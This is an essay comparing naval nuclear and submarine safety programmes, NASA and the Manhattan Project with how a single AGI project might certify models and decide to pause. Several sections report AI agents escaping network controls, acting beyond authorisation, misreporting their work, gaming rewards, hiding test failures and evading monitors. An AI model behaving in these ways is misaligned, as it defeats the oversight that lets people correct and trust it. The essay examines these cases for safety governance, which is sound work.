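Admiral Hyman Rickover set up Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. It is responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design to final disposal. Its director serves for eight years and holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. President Reagan set out these arrangements in an executive order when Rickover retired in 1982, and Congress later made them law.

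In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman described the office to the same congressional committee that heard Sullivan. As director, he personally chose every member of his headquarters staff and every naval officer who joined the programme. The present director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, according to *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026).

Bowman had a headquarters staff of only about 380, and about 50 people reported directly to him. His senior managers had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. An engineer who helped design a component could be responsible for it years later, when it was in service, so she had good reason to worry about faults that might be slow to appear.

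The office tries to deal with small problems before they grow. Ship commanders routinely report to the director, and his staff ask which other ships a problem could affect, what the worst outcome would be, and who disagrees. If the staff can't agree on what to do, the director hears both sides himself. The office decides which solutions are technically acceptable before it considers cost and schedule.

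An office like this seems likely to have shared blind spots. One person chooses the staff, nearly all arrive straight from college and take the same courses, and many never work anywhere else. The office tries to counter this by encouraging minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers are supposed to look for objections themselves. A small group also keeps in touch with civilian safety bodies and checks that everyone else's safety practices are working.

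### What the record shows

By 2003, the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). This record is impressive, but it can't show that the risk is zero. By the usual statistical standards, the risk of an accident could have been as high as about one in 1,800 per reactor per year. For the 103 reactors the Navy had in 2003, a risk that high would mean an accident about every 18 years on average.

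The figures for submarines are harder to interpret. Sullivan says the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost only one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and wasn't SUBSAFE certified.

The Navy wanted to shorten submarine overhauls because of the Cold War, so the Chief of Naval Operations let Scorpion have a reduced overhaul and put off the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion also lacked the new emergency surfacing system. Its loss doesn't prove that SUBSAFE works, because Leveson reports that the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding, and Sullivan said SUBSAFE wouldn't have prevented the loss. Scorpion is better evidence that a single owner in a hurry can set aside its own safety rules.

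Submarines were also getting safer before SUBSAFE. Leveson's list, which has 15 losses instead of 16, includes only three between 1945 and the start of the programme. Scorpion was the only loss from then until 2010. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the chance of at least three of those four losses falling in the first 18 years would be about 7%. Leaving out Scorpion reduces this to about 2%. So SUBSAFE probably helped, but there are too few losses to show how much, and submarines improved in other ways too.

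An accident in January 2005 gives more direct evidence. The submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain head-on, and one crew member died. But the hull didn't flood, the emergency surfacing system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

### Why steel is easier to certify than a model

Submarine engineers know what they need to measure. They can calculate the pressure at a given depth and test whether a piece of steel can withstand it. An AI model, unlike steel, can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in deployment.

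An AGI project could still use objective quality evidence for much of its work, such as records of which grader it used, how many tests ran and who approved each change. It could also copy SUBSAFE's narrow focus by drawing a boundary around the systems that let people monitor a model and shut it down. But a full set of these records would show only that the engineers had followed the rules, not that the rules could reveal whether a model was pretending to be aligned.

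In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise earlier research on organisations that seem to avoid accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to the researchers who studied them, staff in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work and use stable processes. Dulac and colleagues think reducing risk is much harder when technical knowledge is incomplete. Their example is the space shuttle, whose engineers didn't fully understand why foam came off its fuel tank even after two decades of trying to fix it. An AGI project would probably have more in common with the shuttle than with a submarine.

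Submarines also change slowly. Houston says research and design for the Navy's newest missile submarines began in fiscal year 2010, and construction in 2021. By contrast, four AI developers released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. An AGI project that copied the Navy's methods would have to either work much more slowly than these developers or certify models much faster than the Navy certifies submarines.

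The Navy also learned from its mistakes at sea. It created SUBSAFE because of the Thresher disaster and changed the programme's safety criteria 37 times in the next 11 years. An AGI project that might not survive its first serious accident would have to get more of its rules right beforehand.

However, the Navy built these programmes during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which suggests that a project can keep strict rules during a race, at least most of the time. This makes a merged Western project look more promising even if China keeps racing, but it also weakens the argument that companies need to merge to be careful.

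Delay may have harmed the Navy less than it would harm an AGI project. In 2003 the Navy had about 70 nuclear submarines, so it could keep one in port for repairs and still send out the others. A single project training only one frontier model might have no substitute if it had to stop.

### Three decades of false test results

SUBSAFE's rules didn't stop a supplier from selling the Navy bad steel for decades. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings that other companies used to build submarine hulls. Its director of metallurgy falsified test results for 32 years to hide that many castings had failed, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The false results covered more than 240 batches of steel, about half of the foundry's castings for the Navy, and affected 30 submarines.

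A laboratory employee discovered altered test cards in May 2017. The director of metallurgy went to prison, and court filings contain no evidence that the foundry's managers had known about the fraud before the discovery. Since the discovery, the Navy has spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk to the submarines, and it still has to monitor some of the parts.

The fault was common, but the records that auditors were supposed to trust hid it. If half the castings were substandard, inspectors who retested just five at random would have had about a 97% chance of finding a bad one, while reading thousands of false results might never have revealed the fault. So auditors at an AGI project should rerun some tests themselves, on software and graders they control, instead of only checking that the paperwork is complete.

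Owning the foundry instead of relying on a private supplier might not have helped the Navy, because the company that owned it apparently didn't know about the fraud either. The Navy needed an independent way to check the steel, or an employee inside the foundry who noticed the altered cards sooner and felt able to report them.

### One owner or divided authority?

NASA was also a single owner running a dangerous government programme, but it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In 2003, foam from Columbia's fuel tank damaged the shuttle during launch, and it broke up on its return, killing all seven crew. The board that investigated the accident compared NASA with the Navy.

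| | Submarines under SUBSAFE | Space shuttle before the Columbia accident |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | US Navy | NASA |
| Control of technical requirements | An authority independent of the programme manager | The shuttle programme controlled both engineering and safety |
| Checks on compliance | A separate office | A review process that wasn't fully independent |
| Budget pressure | Relatively little | The programme manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule |
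| Lessons from accidents | Extensive training based on past losses | Mostly informal |

In 1990, government auditors warned that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was still a problem 13 years later. In 2002, a task force recommended giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop the launch. That arrangement would have been much closer to how SUBSAFE certifies a submarine.

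Each organisation had a single owner, so ownership can't explain why the Navy did better. Divided authority might, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the shuttle was also harder to understand and had many more unresolved problems. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and was flying with over 3,000 waivers, which allowed launches despite these problems.

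SUBSAFE's own history also complicates the explanation. Its safety and quality office became independent only in 1985, so the Navy had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine before all three present authorities were in place. The office may add little, or the Navy may have been lucky. Luck probably played some part, since the new office's audits soon found discrepancies. A wider review then found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat requirements as goals.

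Naval Reactors concentrates more power in one person than SUBSAFE does. Bowman thought everyone should be responsible for safety, so he didn't want a separate department for it. But the fleet operates the reactors within limits that Naval Reactors sets, so a captain who wants to get his ship to sea can't relax the rules himself. The office that writes the rules is less concerned with the ship's schedule.

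Single ownership probably helped the Navy apply the same rules everywhere and send warnings to everyone who needed them. Divided authority made those rules harder to ignore, though a senior enough officer could still ignore them, as Scorpion's deferred inspections show. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Rickover warned Congress against crediting his programme's success to any one feature, because each depended on the others. A government that copied the Navy's unified ownership without its independent authorities could end up with a programme more like NASA's.

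### Several owners under one strict regulator

SUBSAFE already depends on organisations with many different owners. Leveson says about 40,000 people work in the US submarine safety programme, a large share of them for private contractors, and that both public and private shipyards take part. The Navy owns the submarines and writes the rules, which it can enforce simply by refusing to certify a submarine until the companies building it have met them.

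In 2003 the American nuclear power industry had 103 reactors, the same number as the Navy, but they belonged to separate companies under one civilian regulator. The industry had the accident at Three Mile Island, while the Navy reports no reactor accidents. This is some evidence for a single owner, but it rests on one accident, and naval reactors differ from commercial ones in size and use. The regulator also had communication problems at the time, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stricter regulator would have done.

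Commercial aviation is a more encouraging example of safety under separate owners. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, there were 18 airplane crashes in 1955, when there were relatively few flights. In 2010, American airlines had one major accident, when the country had about 10 million commercial flights a year.

Many competing airlines share data from their flight recorders with each other and with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, after removing details that would identify the crew. If a fault appears once in a million flights, an airline with a tenth of the country's flights will see it about once a year, while the industry as a whole will see it about ten times. The shared data have led airlines to change their procedures and the regulator to change how it manages traffic at some airports.

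Aviation staff can also report problems without fear of punishment, as long as they didn't deliberately break the rules or commit a crime. This encourages reporting but can distort the data. One study of helicopter incidents found that rule violations were by far the largest category of reports, perhaps because people reported them to protect themselves. AI companies could offer similar protection, but concealed faults would be harder to count than the events recorded in flight data.

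An outside checker can help even if it doesn't own what it checks. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research organisation, independently verifies that rockets are ready before US Air Force launches. It isn't under pressure to save money or meet a schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for these rockets, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. It credits the verification process with much of the improvement, though the two groups probably launched different mixes of rockets and payloads.

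A regulator that wanted to match SUBSAFE would need to set technical requirements for training and testing models, and have the power to block a release. It would also need its own experts. Bowman thought the government had to keep much of the technical expertise in-house so that it could be an informed and demanding customer. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 falls well short of this.

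The regulator could copy SUBSAFE's 24-hour reports fairly easily, and could recruit auditors from several AI companies if it found a way to protect their trade secrets. Naval Reactors' responsibility for a machine's whole life would be harder to copy, because the regulator could require a company to keep records for decades but couldn't make the engineer who designed a grader stay long enough to deal with the consequences.

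## Would a single project stop when it should?

The Navy owned Scorpion and could have kept it in port, but the Chief of Naval Operations let it sail without its SUBSAFE inspections. An AGI project could also be able to stop and choose not to. A merged project would be more able to stop, at least if no rival existed abroad, but it is harder to judge whether it would be more willing to. The Manhattan Project kept going after its rival had dropped out, while AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 with rivals close behind.

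### No agreement to negotiate

Pausing a training run is technically simple, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects the delay to come from getting permission. Competing companies that want to pause together must also agree on what to pause and for how long, stay within antitrust law, and find a way to check that nobody is cheating. A single owner only has to decide to pause, and nobody overtakes it while it waits.

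Suppose any given developer has a 30% chance of halting when it sees some worrying evidence. If five companies decide independently, all five halt only about once in 400 cases, whereas a single owner halts 30% of the time. But at least one of the five halts 83% of the time, and its explanation might alarm the others or their governments. So a merger helps most when everyone has to stop at once, but it may do harm when one early warning would be enough.

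Another advantage, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that a single project could write one list of conditions for pausing without a less careful competitor gaining by ignoring it. By contrast, Anthropic's policy now makes pausing depend partly on how far ahead of its competitors the company is.

These advantages shrink if another country has a project of its own. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Merging the American companies wouldn't remove the Chinese competition he describes.

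### The bomb after Germany

In November 1944, a Manhattan Project intelligence team called Alsos searched the offices of German physicists in Strasbourg, which the Allies had just captured. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from their papers that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

The Manhattan Project first hurried because its leaders feared a German bomb, but it didn't slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Los Alamos tested the first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he didn't think the laboratory had ever worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. Bostrom worried that a project might race against a rival it wrongly believed in, but this project kept racing even after its leaders learned they had no German rival.

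Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. By most accounts he was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. He couldn't use the news to persuade his colleagues because, as he recalled in a 1985 essay, he had agreed not to discuss his reasons. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

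Rotblat also said that others most often stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would turn out to be right. Some wanted to wait until after the test to debate the bomb's use, or thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Feynman later blamed himself because, once Germany had lost, he never reconsidered his reason for joining.

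Scientists in Chicago did object, but mostly to using the bomb rather than to building it. In June 1945, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island first. But ten days earlier, the committee advising the secretary of war had recommended using it against Japan without warning. That committee's scientific panel, which included Oppenheimer, then said it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman to hold back. It went through Army channels, and he apparently never saw it.

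Historians have several explanations for why the work continued. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein emphasise an assumption, dating from the start of the project, that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Truman learned what the project was only after becoming president in April 1945, and he inherited both the assumption and the people who held it. The project had also cost about $2 billion, and an adviser had warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if it failed. Gar Alperovitz gives more weight to the wish to impress the Soviet Union. J. Samuel Walker thinks several of these motives combined with the wish to end the war with Japan quickly.

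The war makes the Manhattan Project an imperfect test. Soldiers were still dying, so delay could mean more deaths even though Germany had no bomb, and nobody had found a dangerous fault in the American one. The project abandoned the plutonium gun design in 1944, as soon as Segrè's group showed it wouldn't work. Its leaders would drop a design that stood in the way of their goal, but they would not reconsider the goal. A model that conceals failed tests would look like progress to an AGI project's leaders, so stopping it might seem to them more like giving up the goal than dropping a bad design.

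### Pauses with a rival close behind

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026. In each case in the table, the company made the decision itself.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the coming Astra model had critical cyber abilities | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
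| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Restarted after new security requirements were in place |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The break-ins it disclosed on 30 July | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Resumed on 1 October |
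| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned October release shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first two on 18 August. The company used the two weeks to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power it monitors. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI didn't reply when reporters asked when the two weeks had begun, Shepparton News reports. The company explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when the largest run restarted.

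Anthropic's pause was also partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, during which it built a monitor for models probing or escaping their environments. Some environments stayed shut until staff could review them by hand or the company had a better monitor. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 around this time. The post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* supposes that this model had finished training well before, so the pause could delay only later ones.

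OpenAI's September halt was the broadest. An agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also said it would never resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on government websites. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

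OpenAI said it restarted training 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days seem to be counted from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run, so the wider halt may have been shorter.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI withheld it over test results, not after a break-in. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it gave up less readily on hard tasks than its predecessor, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A different model had reached the chatbot. OpenAI released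 a successor to Astra less than eight weeks after shelving it.

Anthropic had also stopped some work before the summer's break-ins came to light. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after noticing that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. So developers can act on fairly weak signs of a fault, at least when that means losing days of training or going a month without new environments.

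### Too short for some repairs

The pauses show that stopping is possible despite competition, but they were brief and a lot of other work continued. A company that is two months ahead can pause for two weeks and still be in front. In the earlier example, one round of retraining a model and testing the repair took nine weeks, which is longer than any of the pauses whose length is known.

The companies may not have needed a longer pause. Much of the work was on test environments, network controls and monitoring, and engineers can repair a leaking test environment faster than they can change what a model is inclined to do. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted because it had finished the repairs or because it couldn't wait any longer.

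Evidence about the models was mixed. In OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. But Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. A good result on a test modelled on a past incident may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in new situations.

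OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it publicly until the 23rd, after testing its defences with teams of its own agents. The agents had found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. The day before the announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had published weaknesses from their pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The evaluators hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

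### The employees' letter

By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter on pacing the frontier that called for greater coordination. The company explained the reasoning in a post that distinguishes two kinds of pacing. A company paces itself by choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Pacing across the field means guarding against a race to the bottom, which requires an arrangement between companies and governments that outsiders can verify.

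A company that pauses alone can repair its own test environments, but it can't stop a less careful rival from training the next model. It also can't easily prove that it has paused. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause only when most of it was over, so OpenAI could hardly have considered it when deciding how long to wait.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi and colleagues report that AI executives and researchers increasingly doubt they can safely slow down alone. Altman, however, said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption, but that pacing didn't mean stopping and progress would stay rapid.

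The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* quotes two people outside the largest companies who object to a joint slowdown. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that a few powerful labs in one country would set the rules for everyone. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks the necessary cooperation between companies and governments is highly unrealistic at present. A merger would avoid Wachter's objection within one country, since a single owner would have nobody to cooperate with, but it would strengthen Gomez's.

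### Who would hold the switch

OpenAI apparently didn't need the government's permission to delay its Astra model in August. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If a national project made the same decision, the president could overrule it.

President Trump's remarks in September suggest how he might have used that power. He told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Bessent had also argued against pausing, but he feared the lead was small enough that China might pull ahead.

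This supports Forethought's worry that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. In the model of racing teams, a developer with a larger lead can be more careful because it wants to avoid disaster as well as win. But a government that sees the lead itself as the achievement may not give up any of it to be more careful.

In the earlier example of a project with no rival, a 3% chance of a fault justified halting, because the fault would do 100 units of harm and halting only 3. But suppose the president has promised AGI before an election and counts missing that date as another 40 units of harm. He will then refuse to halt until the fault is at least 43% likely, and most of the benefit of a merger that removed every rival would be lost.

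Trump was talking about private companies, though, and a president who would be blamed for a disaster at his own project might be more cautious. Trump had also just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. A single project would let one president prevent a halt, but a later president could have quite different views and would need to persuade only one organisation to stop.

### Rules for stopping and restarting

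A project could make a halt depend less on its leaders' mood by setting the conditions for one in advance. If the rule is to stop training whenever a model conceals failed tests in more than one job in 1,000, managers can't decide after seeing the result that one in 200 is acceptable. The people measuring the rate would also have to be different from those who want training to continue, or the project might avoid looking for concealed failures.

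Rules like this can still fail in practice. In August, OpenAI said that if its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The 20 September run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alert, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

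Hastings-Woodhouse would let any worried member of the technical staff halt a run immediately by going through a designated colleague. This colleague would never interact with the model, so the model couldn't manipulate them. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, partly to prevent sabotage. Before moving to a new stage of development, the team would have to present a safety case and get approval from a supermajority of the board.

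Whether a project stops can depend heavily on whether its board must vote to continue or vote to stop. Suppose a decision needs six of nine votes, and the evidence is weak enough that each member is equally likely to favour stopping or continuing. The project stops about 75% of the time if six votes are needed to continue, but about 25% of the time if six are needed to stop. A project meant to stop on weak evidence should therefore require a supermajority to continue.

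The board members' jobs, pay and career prospects would also have to be safe even if AGI arrived late, and the board would need its own evaluators to check the repairs before a restart. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority by law. A president determined to continue could still try to replace the members, but it would be harder to do so quietly, unless the project was so secret that nobody outside it knew the board had voted to stop.
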